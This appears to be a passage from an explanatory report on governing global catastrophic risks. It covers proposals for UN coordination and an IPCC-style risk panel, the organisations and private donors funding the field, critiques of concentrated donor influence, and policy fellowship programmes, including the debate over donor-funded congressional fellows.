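1. In 2021 Guterres proposed a platform that would start automatically in a large enough crisis.
2. The draft of January 2024 encouraged him to write the procedures and convene a platform when needed.
3. By July the draft asked him to develop the procedures with member states, and it added protections for national consent and the role of the Security Council.
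4. In August it asked him only to present procedures for member states to consider. It also specified that an armed conflict was not in itself a qualifying shock.
5. The adopted pact asks him to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response within his existing authority. It doesn't mention a platform.

Just before the summit, Hoffman predicted that governments would agree to some kind of coordination mechanism. According to its *Action 54(a)*, the UN set up an internal team in 2025, which prepared a short paper on existing mechanisms and planned to consult member states late that year. There is no public sign of what came of those talks.

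### An international panel on catastrophic risks

A body that assessed the risks but had no power over the response would be a less threatening way to fill the central gap. Some researchers want a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Hundreds of scientists review published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own, and state how confident they are in each conclusion.

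A panel on catastrophic risks could publish a similar assessment every few years. It could agree on definitions, describe how each hazard might unfold, give ranges of probability where the evidence allows, and list the questions that most need research. It could also publish short reports when something changed quickly. Countries that can't afford an assessment like RAND's could use the results in their national plans. The UN's Global Risk Report of 2025 mainly records which risks survey respondents thought were important, so it doesn't provide this kind of assessment.

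Who appoints the members would largely determine how independent the panel was and how much governments listened to it. Existing panels offer three models.

| Panel | Who chooses the experts | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations nominate them; an elected bureau of scientists selects the authors | Large assessments every five to seven years |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly appoints 40 people recommended by the Secretary-General | A yearly report, excluding military uses |
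| UN panel on the effects of nuclear war | The Secretary-General appoints 21 people | One report, due in 2027 |

Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. This makes it hard for them to reject the findings later, but it is slow and gives every government a chance to soften the text. Softening would do more damage to the work of a panel on catastrophic risks than it does to the IPCC's, because the panel's most important conclusions would concern unlikely events on which scientists disagree. Its summaries might leave out the worst cases, which it would exist to assess. The AI panel's method is quicker, but it doesn't guarantee political support. The United States voted against the panel's appointments in February 2026.

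A new panel would differ from existing ones mainly in scope. It could study how hazards interact, for example how a pandemic might interrupt geoengineering, and check whether action against one risk makes another worse. Reviewing each hazard from the beginning would duplicate the work of the IPCC, the WHO and the AI panel, so it would do better to use their findings and concentrate on extreme cases and on neglected hazards such as volcanoes.

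An international panel would have problems that climate scientists mostly avoid. Governments keep much of the evidence on nuclear command systems secret, and a detailed public assessment of engineered pathogens could help an attacker. RAND's doubts about comparing such different hazards would also apply to the panel.

Better knowledge might not change much. Rhodes and Kemp describe climate change as one of the best-studied risks in international law, but found that the existing rules had not steered the world away from dangerous warming. A panel is most likely to help where governments have overlooked a danger, and least likely where they understand it but disagree about who should give something up. A panel would still be cheap. The IPCC costs very roughly $10 million a year to run, because its authors work unpaid.

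### Everyone or the capable few

Supporters of universal institutions argue that everybody exposed to a risk should have a say in managing it. For example, a nuclear war between two countries could cause famine in a hundred others. Universal bodies can also reach places that a small group would miss, which matters for pandemics because an outbreak can start anywhere. Stauffer and colleagues add that no institution has the legitimacy to act alone on a global scale.

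Some reformers want to rebuild the UN. Lopez-Claros and Falk have collected proposals from 28 contributors for reforming old institutions and creating new ones to deal with catastrophic risks. Changing the UN Charter would be extremely difficult because two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify any amendment.

The UN is also short of money. It cut 21% of its posts for 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN80 Initiative* (2026). Guterres told member states they must pay their contributions in full or change the financial rules to avoid a "budget breakdown", according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's General Assembly Remarks on Priorities for 2026*. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) says that political support for international organisations is also falling quickly. In January 2026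 the United States announced that it would leave dozens of international bodies, including the IPCC. A large new UN agency for catastrophic risk is therefore very unlikely in the next few years.

Small groups of countries can move faster, and for some risks they include nearly every country whose agreement is needed. Russia and the United States own about 86% of the world's nuclear warheads, and American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models. But negotiating outside the UN doesn't remove great-power rivalry, because the rivals are the countries that have to agree. A group of allies such as the G7 can cooperate more easily, but it excludes Russia and China. More small groups would also add to the fragmentation that Rhodes and Kemp criticise, and poorer countries already struggle to send people to the many separate talks.

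The right form of international coordination depends on how many countries have to act. One capable country could deflect an asteroid on everyone's behalf. For other risks, a single failure could cause a catastrophe, as when one lax laboratory releases a dangerous virus. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of keeping a rule, the chance that all of them did would be only 14%. Even if every country joins an agreement on these risks, the weakest members will need money and technical help to comply.

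A small group of countries can also give others a reason to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Rhodes and Kemp credit the treaty's success largely to this rule and its enforcement. The American screening rules for synthetic DNA could put similar pressure on foreign suppliers. Trade pressure would do little about nuclear weapons, because the states that have them don't depend on a market that others could close.

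Asteroid defence combines restricted and open membership. The group that plans deflections admits only members that can contribute to a space mission. It works with a UN committee that reports to the General Assembly, and any UN member state can apply to join that committee. This arrangement costs little and gives countries outside the planning group a way to object. It is easier to run than a similar arrangement for AI or nuclear weapons would be, because no government gains an advantage from an asteroid.

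## The organisations and who pays for them

Only governments can adopt most of the policies described so far, but research institutes, think tanks and charities propose many of them. The groups that work on several catastrophic risks at once are mostly small and young, and a few private donors pay for much of their work. Older organisations usually concentrate on a single hazard, such as nuclear weapons or infectious disease.

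### How work passes between them

University researchers study how a disaster might happen and how bad it could be. Policy analysts turn that research into specific proposals, which advocates take to legislators and officials. Technical organisations build the tools a policy needs, such as screening software or tests for AI models. Government offices write the rules and run the programmes. Funders decide which private groups can afford to hire staff.

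Several of these groups have contributed to the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) helped set up a separate body in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to make screening easier for suppliers. IBBIS released a free screening tool, the Common Mechanism, which suppliers can use instead of writing their own. Founders Pledge and its members helped pay for this work. The American government has made screening a condition of research funding.

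Governments also request research, as when the Department of Homeland Security asked RAND to assess global catastrophic risks. Former officials often help outside groups understand what the government can use. NTI, the Carnegie Endowment and Harvard's Belfer Center brought together former senior officials from both major US parties, who wrote a strategy for stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons (NTI, 2026).

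Groups doing similar work don't always know about one another. American policymakers complained to Founders Pledge that nobody had an overview of the many unofficial talks between rival powers. The charity responded in 2024 by granting $429,000 for a twice-yearly forum, designed with the US National Academy of Sciences, where officials can meet the organisers of these talks.

### Fifteen organisations

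The table lists some of the main organisations at the end of 2026. The spending figures for CEPI and for NTI's biological work come from *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a rough estimate from early 2024.

| Organisation | Founded | Base | Risks | Main work, with size where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2011 | United States | All | Policy research |
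| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Cambridge | All | University research |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | About 2019 | London | AI, biological risks, government risk management | Advice to British officials |
| Global Shield | By 2024 | United States | All | Advocacy; $2.9 million in grants from its two known backers |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 2021 | Geneva | Several, especially AI | Advice to diplomats at the UN |
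| Global Challenges Foundation | 2012 | Stockholm | Climate, ecological collapse, weapons, military AI | Reports and grants; began with about 500 million kronor |
| RAND | 1948 | California | All | Research for governments; over 1,000 staff, mostly on other subjects |
| NTI | 2001 | Washington | Nuclear, biological | Policy analysis and new institutions; about $4.8 million a year on biological work |
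| SIPRI | 1966 | Stockholm | Nuclear and other weapons | Data on arsenals and military spending |
| Pacific Forum | 1975 | Hawaii | Nuclear | Unofficial talks with China and Russia |
| CEPI | 2017 | Oslo | Pandemics | Vaccine development; about $180 million a year |
| IBBIS | 2024 | Geneva | Engineered pandemics | DNA screening tools and standards |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | 2023 | Washington | Pandemics | Better respirators and germ-killing light |
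| METR | 2023 | California | AI | Tests of AI models |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | 2017 | Colorado | Loss of harvests | Research on emergency food |

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, is missing from the list because it closed in April 2024. In its final account, the institute blamed the university's philosophy faculty, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. It therefore closed because of its relations with the university, not because donors lost interest. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, closed in 2025. A university gives researchers credibility and access to students, but it can shut down a centre that outside donors would keep funding.

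### Who writes the research

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched a database of academic work for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". They found 3,437 documents, grouped those with overlapping reference lists, and removed groups that used the phrases in other senses, such as the danger of an illness to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten main groups, including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security.

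The number of documents rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or roughly 23% a year. It dipped in 2020, when many researchers probably turned to COVID-19. More documents cover AI than any other specific hazard, with climate change close behind.

Authors in the United States and Britain produced around 60% of the publications, and very few authors live outside rich OECD countries. About 75% of authors are men, or about 85% in food security, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Seth Baum of GCRI and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have published the most. Many of the other prolific authors work at ALLFED, GCRI or CSER, or used to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, so people who live far from these organisations may struggle to enter the field.

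The search probably exaggerates this concentration because it used only two English phrases. It misses people who write in other languages and specialists who study the same disasters without using either phrase. Nuclear war, for example, does not form its own group, although scientists have studied it for decades. The gender figures come from software that guesses gender from first names. Even so, the imbalance is too large for these errors to explain fully. Five of the nine authors work at ALLFED or CSER, so they were partly reviewing their own institutions and had little reason to make those institutions look unrepresentative.

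### The largest donor

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is by far the largest private donor in this field. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Much of that went to other causes, such as malaria and farm animal welfare.

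Coefficient Giving's spending on catastrophic risk has risen quickly. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, including efforts to bring more people into the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million in 2026 when it published the figures.

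### Spending by risk

Nobody publishes a complete account of private spending on these risks. The AI figure in the table is the sum of the estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 list that is partly based on guesses and includes some money twice. The nuclear figure is an older estimate by Founders Pledge.

| Risk | Private donations | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | About $550 million in 2025; about $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | Main funders of AI safety |
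| Catastrophic pandemics | $65 million in 2025; over $150 million by late 2026 | Coefficient Giving only |
| Nuclear war | About $47 million a year from 2014 to 2020 | All philanthropy on nuclear security |
| Several risks | $1.7 million in 2025 | Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund only |

On these figures, donors expected to spend nearly 40 times as much on AI in 2026 as they spent on nuclear security in a typical year of the 2010s. The comparison leaves out governments, which spend far more than donors on some risks. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* estimates that governments may spend as much as $100 billion a year on biosecurity.

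The same estimate puts private giving for biosecurity at about $1 billion a year. Most of it comes from large health funders, led by the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, and goes to vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on pathogens. Only about 4% comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money. But those donors may supply more than 80% of the private money aimed specifically at catastrophic biological risk, which pays for work such as far-ultraviolet light and DNA screening. The researcher made the estimate in under 40 hours, on a contract from Open Philanthropy, and expected the totals to be wrong by a factor of two or three. The split between the two kinds of donor is more believable than the exact amounts, although the health funders' ordinary vaccine research would also help in a catastrophe.

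Funding for nuclear policy has shrunk while funding for AI has grown. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* records more than $30 million in closing grants between 2020 and 2023, after which the foundation left the field. Founders Pledge estimated the resulting shortfall at over $7 million, even after Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had begun to fund nuclear work. The largest remaining donor, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, has given about $160 million to nuclear security over four decades, less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in one month.

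Several of the remaining nuclear funders formed a consortium in 2025 that started with up to $10.2 million. Carnegie promised up to $4 million of this over two years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). The consortium's first grants covered only about 8% of the more than $68 million in proposals that looked promising, based on figures in Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. This is better evidence of a funding shortage than the number of applications, although it comes from Longview, which is asking for donations.

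Hazards outside the main categories get very little funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of this under AI and 7% under biosecurity, which leaves roughly $2.4 million for everything else. ALLFED appealed that year for $800,000 to avoid cutting half of its programmes.

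However, a lack of money isn't always what limits grants. Founders Pledge collected $8.3 million for its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in 2025 but granted only $1.7 million, and had about $7.5 million left in early December. Much of the money arrived late in the year, and the managers planned to spend most of it over the following quarters. A small fund may also need time to find projects that meet its standards.

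### How two donors backed Global Shield

Global Shield began as a small team that urgently needed money. Rumtin Sepasspour had published his case for all-hazards policy in 2023, but someone still had to present it to legislators. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, and six of the charity's members together gave $550,000, which let the team continue its work and launch the organisation.

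Open Philanthropy recommended two further grants to Global Shield, worth $2.32 million over two years, for advocacy that would start in the United States and Australia. The grants average $1.16 million a year, about twice the launch grant, and make up 81% of the $2.87 million that the two donors gave in total. Global Shield may have other income, but it would probably have to shrink if Open Philanthropy stopped funding it.

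In September 2024, Global Shield held a meeting on the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act for members of Congress and staff from FEMA and RAND. RAND published its assessment soon afterwards, though it had started work on it long before. Founders Pledge says the assessment was the basis for the Department of Homeland Security's report to Congress, which the department does not appear to have published. Global Shield also worked with Congress to require a new review of the government's continuity plans, a requirement that legislators had dropped from the original act.

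Without the launch grant, the team might have broken up, or it might have found another donor a few months later, so Founders Pledge can't claim all the credit for what followed. A donor's categories can also affect a field. Global Shield campaigns on every kind of global catastrophe, but Open Philanthropy made the larger grants under its programmes on AI and biosecurity, and a group that worked only on volcanoes would fit neither programme.

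### The criticism by Cremer and Kemp

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that a small, unrepresentative community had too much influence over the study of existential risk. They called the community's outlook the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combined the hope that technology will transform human beings with the beliefs that a future with more happy lives is better and that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority.

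Cremer and Kemp thought these values had entered the field's basic definitions. Bostrom counts both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. Someone who expects humanity to settle other planets might therefore consider it a disaster if a stable, contented society stayed on Earth, though most people would not. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of what makes a future good. They also wanted the public to have more say over which risks are acceptable, since everyone has to live with them.

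They also warned that researchers who share assumptions may overlook the same dangers, especially those that arise from interacting weaknesses in society rather than from one dramatic hazard. They added that people who believe the stakes are almost infinite may accept extreme measures, such as worldwide surveillance, to prevent a small risk.

Cremer wrote separately that the two of them had lost friends and collaborators because of the paper, and that they had argued with colleagues over whether it would put their institutions' funding at risk. She called on effective altruists to break up their large funding bodies, pay for critical work, and give more people influence over grants.

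The spending figures support the complaint about concentrated power. Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the AI safety money listed for 2025. Together, the listed funders have only about 110 full-time staff working on AI safety grants, and they expected to distribute about $1.8 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had two people to distribute an expected $250 million.

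### Replies to the criticism

Defenders of the current donors can reply that most of the policies don't depend on the disputed values. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more gives no weight to future generations, and Congress defined existential risk as human extinction alone. A voter who has never heard of longtermism can still want better masks and a working hotline. This is a good defence of the policies, but it doesn't explain why AI receives so much more money than the other risks. That choice depends on estimates of AI risk, and the 2022 forecasting tournament showed that well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of eight.

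They can also point out that the field might not have had this money otherwise. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when few other donors were interested. Without its grants, the field would probably have been smaller and no more varied. But Cremer wanted donors to share control of the money, which they could do without giving less.

The evidence on whether donors suppress dissent is thin. Kemp kept working at CSER, which Tallinn helped to found, and later co-wrote *Climate Endgame* and the review by Jehn and colleagues. But one critic's experience doesn't show how many others stayed silent. A better test would be to survey grant recipients anonymously, particularly on whether they had dropped a topic or softened a conclusion to please a donor.

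Academic research has also become more varied as the donors have grown. Jehn and colleagues found that the early literature was largely philosophical or general, and that since 2010 it has spread more evenly across subjects. If large donors dictated what academics study, the gap between the amount of research on AI and on climate change would probably be wider. But universities pay many of these academics, and policy groups seldom have a comparable source of income, so donors may influence advocacy much more than research.

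### Signs of diversification

Coefficient Giving's share of the listed AI safety funding was due to fall from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to about 56% in 2026, even as its grants more than doubled. Longview expected to direct about $350 million, up from $60 million, and the OpenAI Foundation was making its first grants. Smaller donors also have more ways to give, and about 2,000 people do so through one of Longview's funds, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

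Coefficient Giving is trying to attract donors other than Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that such donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the money the organisation directed. That total is weak evidence of outside funding for work on catastrophic risk, because the two largest shared funds Coefficient Giving has announced are for lead poisoning and economic growth.

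The nuclear consortium is more varied. Carnegie Corporation of New York has funded nuclear work since long before effective altruism. The Global Challenges Foundation, which Carnegie welcomed as a partner after the first round, comes from a different tradition and gives much more attention to the environment. Johan Rockström, a climate scientist who has sat on the foundation's board, contributed to the section on the stability of the Earth system in its 2026 report, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025). Consortium members also control their own grant decisions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, so an applicant whom one funder rejects could still persuade another.

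Counting the AI funders separately overstates their independence from one another. Open Philanthropy helped pay for Longview's early operations. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others. Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures all fund AI safety, and all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

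These investments create a conflict of interest, because a donor who owns part of an AI company could lose money if governments slow the industry down. The conflict doesn't always determine what donors support. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities, all of which could reduce the value of his shares.

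## Training programmes and routes into the field

Policy on catastrophic risk needs people who understand both a technical subject and how governments work. A virologist may know which experiments are dangerous but not which committee could restrict them, and the committee's staff may be unable to tell whether an expert witness is exaggerating. Several programmes now teach both kinds of knowledge and place some of their trainees in government, often with money from the donors who fund the rest of the field.

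### The shortage of expertise

US House offices lost 3,040 staff members between 1979 and 2015, according to Brookings figures cited in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group. POGO's earlier investigation, *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, quotes a former congressional analyst who estimated that Congress had cut its research and analytical staff by about a third over 40 years. It also cites a study that attributed Congress's trouble keeping talented people to low pay and high turnover. A one-year fellowship fixes neither problem, but it can give an office an expert it couldn't otherwise afford.

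Remco Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs one of the largest placement programmes. He thinks government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists can't overpower them, and hopes that fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary.

### Four kinds of programme

Introductory courses let people find out whether the subject suits them without a large commitment. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, runs online courses on AI safety and biosecurity in which participants read set texts and discuss them in small groups.

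Research fellowships give people two or three months and a supervisor to help them write something they can show to employers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in Washington and ERA in Cambridge have all run them. ERA used to cover several catastrophic risks but has since concentrated on AI.

Placement programmes put people to work in government offices and think tanks. Horizon and TechCongress do this in Washington. Talos, in Brussels, trains people in European AI policy and helps them find placements, mostly in think tanks.

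The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security started its Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, a network for mid-career professionals, in 2012. Fellows attend workshops over a year and meet people from other agencies, laboratories and companies, whom they might need to call during an outbreak.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Who it is for | What participants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Days to weeks | None; courses usually free | Beginners and people changing career | Read and discuss online |
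| GovAI, IAPS, ERA | About 2 to 3 months | Stipend | Students and early-career researchers | Supervised research |
| Horizon | 6 months for junior fellows; 12 for others, with possible renewal | Base salary of $78,000 (junior), $130,000 (standard) or over $190,000 (senior) | Specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields | Policy work in Congress, agencies or think tanks |
| TechCongress | About 11 months (early career) or 12 to 13 (mid-career) | $96,750 a year for mid-career fellows | Technologists with at least two years' experience or a recent graduate degree | Advise a member of Congress or a committee |
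| Talos | Part-time training, then a placement of some months | Stipend during placement | People entering European AI policy | Training in Brussels and online, then policy work |
| Johns Hopkins | One year, part-time | None; travel costs covered | Early- and mid-career biosecurity professionals | Workshops and meetings |

At the end of 2026, Horizon and TechCongress were both preparing new groups for 2027. Horizon's terms come from its call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress' terms come from its *Application & Fellowship Resources* and *the Senior Congressional innovation Fellowship*. Neither programme's guidance to applicants gives an acceptance rate.

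Horizon's base salary for standard fellows, who can have as little as three years' experience, is about a third higher than the stipend for TechCongress senior fellows, who must have at least eight. Pay at older programmes is closer to TechCongress's. The American Political Science Association paid its congressional fellows $66,000 for nine and a half months in 2025–26, according to its *Prospective Fellow Resources*.

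People who can't move to Washington for a year can apply to Horizon's part-time online accelerator, which runs from September to May. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) recommends it to professionals who need support while changing career and to academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research. Georgetown University's McCourt School addresses the shortage by training existing congressional staff. Its *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* teaches them about technology while they keep their jobs, so the knowledge is more likely to stay in the office.

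### From application to a congressional office

A Horizon fellow who wants to work in Congress in 2027 goes through these steps:

1. The candidate applied by 30 August 2026, choosing the congressional track. Selection involves written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.
2. From January to March the fellow trains part-time and online while keeping an existing job. The course covers how the federal government works and how to write memos, and ends with a weekend in Washington.
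3. In April and May the fellow approaches congressional offices. Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews, but the fellow and the office choose each other.
4. The fellow usually starts in the summer. Horizon pays the salary, and the office supervises the work.

TechCongress works faster, completing its whole selection in eight to ten weeks. Reviewers read the first applications without names. Once selected, fellows spend three weeks in training and about three more finding an office. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* says that offices may not contribute to the stipend. The programme also won't send fellows to the same office two years running, because ethics rules bar fellows from replacing regular staff.

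Once in the office, a fellow reads bills, meets interest groups, briefs the member and may help organise hearings. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a law passed during their year and judges success mainly by what they learn.

The House normally forbids private groups to pay for its official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for educational programmes that mainly benefit the fellow and give special interests no undue advantage. The office should not assign the fellow work that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company can keep paying a scientist who joins the Science Committee for a year, but she can't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. Paid fellows must follow the same conduct and gift rules as employees, but according to the manual, the House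 technically can't enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ.

The Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) also requires the supervising senator to disclose who pays the fellow and how much. Once a fellow has worked in the Senate for more than four weeks, the first report is due within a week. Further reports are due every quarter and when the fellowship ends, and anyone can read them. Fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days must agree to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

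### What the outcome figures show

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was adding 35 in 2026, its largest group so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. Horizon claims in its 2027 call that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after the fellowship.

TechCongress has placed 95 fellows and says that every fellow has found an office. It placed 14 in 2025 and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026 (TechCongress (2025)). About a third of its alumni stay in government, a third join think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy.

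Horizon's 90% includes policy jobs outside government, so it may not be three times as good as TechCongress at keeping people in government. By a similarly broad definition, TechCongress could count at least two-thirds of its alumni and perhaps nearly all of them. Both programmes reported their own figures, and neither appears to have a published independent evaluation. The figures are good evidence that offices want these fellows, who cost them nothing, but much weaker evidence that the programmes change careers or improve policy.

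### Why selection hides the effect

These programmes choose people who are already talented and keen to work in policy. Many would have found policy jobs anyway, so the share of alumni in such jobs overstates the programmes' effect.

Suppose 100 people complete a standard Horizon fellowship and 90 stay in policy. If 70 of those 90 would have worked in policy anyway, the programme added 20 people to the field. Salary, benefits and training money come to $150,000 per fellow, or $15 million in total, so each additional person cost $750,000. If only 40 would have worked in policy anyway, the cost falls to $300,000. The published figures are consistent with both cases. Neither calculation includes the work fellows do during their placements, or the possibility that an alumnus took a job from someone equally good.

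Evaluators could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. A programme with more good finalists than places could also choose among them by lottery, so that any later difference between the groups would come from the fellowship or from chance. But Horizon would need to combine several years of results to get a useful answer, because the groups are small. If 90% of 35 fellows and 70% of 35 unsuccessful finalists ended up in policy, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 38 percentage points.

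Alumni surveys are easier to run, and an organiser can ask people what they would have done otherwise. The answers probably overstate the programme's effect, because grateful alumni are more likely to reply and few people know how their careers would have gone without it. Even a reliable estimate of how many careers the programme changed would not show how much those careers reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

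### The dispute over donor-funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had started the fellowship programme, with a first class of 15, before Horizon took it over. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

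Some critics objected to what they presumed were the fellows' priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought licensing would shield the leading AI companies, two of which had ties to Open Philanthropy and its main donor, from competitors.

Others objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton of POGO called Horizon's programme a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

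Zwetsloot replied that Horizon doesn't pursue particular policies, select applicants for their views on AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive and said that rules for the most advanced models would burden large companies more than small ones. Several of the congressional offices said that senior staff supervised the fellows and that the members of Congress made their own decisions.

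The record partly supports Horizon. By the second half of 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some fellows had also published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. But Politico found that Open Philanthropy, in a document from August 2022, offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A programme can attract like-minded people without testing anyone's beliefs, because people who already share its funder's concerns are more likely to hear of it and apply.

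Horizon listed fellows and their backgrounds on its website, so *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) went too far in describing the influence as covert. Under the disclosure rules, however, a Senate report can name the organisation that pays the fellow without naming its donors, and POGO found no rule requiring the organisation to reveal them.

Compliance with the existing rules has also been poor. POGO compared the Senate's files with a list of 230 Senate placements arranged by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) between 2008 and 2018. Only 42% of those fellows had filed at least one of the two required forms, and 30% had filed both. The House did not require fellows to disclose their pay or sponsors. In 2016, a fellow paid $60,000 by the American Nuclear Society worked on an energy bill that would probably have helped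 the society's members.

Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that AI companies were also helping to fund fellows working on AI in Congress, through AAAS. Five companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, supplied about 35% of the programme's money, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. These companies have a more direct financial interest in AI law than a foundation does, even one whose main donor has invested in an AI company.

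The argument resumed in 2025 over chip export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work.

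The main disagreement is over what counts as a benefit to a sponsor. Congress's rules are easiest to apply to companies that could profit from a law, but Open Philanthropy's goal was a policy one, since it wanted Congress to take catastrophic risk seriously. If that disqualifies a fellow, the same rule would affect many other programmes, perhaps including POGO's own, which had two fellows in the House when it published its review. If it doesn't, any donor with strong views and no obvious financial stake can pay for staff who help write laws on the subject.

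Better disclosure would help under either interpretation. POGO wants the House to adopt the Senate's reporting rules and both chambers to put the forms online. It publishes its own fellows' stipends and limits contact with them to employment matters. Congress could also require programmes to name their original donors, so that legislators could account for possible bias. Congress would remove the problem if it paid for its own experts, but it would have to find the money.

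### Ordinary routes

Most people who work on these risks in government never held a special fellowship. The civil service suits those who want lasting responsibility for a programme and can tolerate slow promotion. A career official could see the catastrophe annex under the American act through from first draft to full exercise, which a fellow spending one year in Washington could hardly do. Britain recruits many graduates through its Fast Stream. In the United States, President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a main route for people with advanced degrees, in February 2025.

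A public policy degree teaches economics, statistics and government, and often leads to internships. It is most useful to people who have little relevant background or need a qualification to change career. It can cost a year or two of earnings as well as tuition. Someone with a doctorate in virology may do better to apply directly to Horizon, which pays its fellows and doesn't require policy experience.

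Technical careers suit people who would rather build DNA screening software or test AI models than write policy memos. They can move into policy later, for example through Horizon's senior fellowship, which typically requires 12 years' experience. Moving from policy to technical work is usually harder, because policy analysts can't easily learn laboratory skills mid-career.

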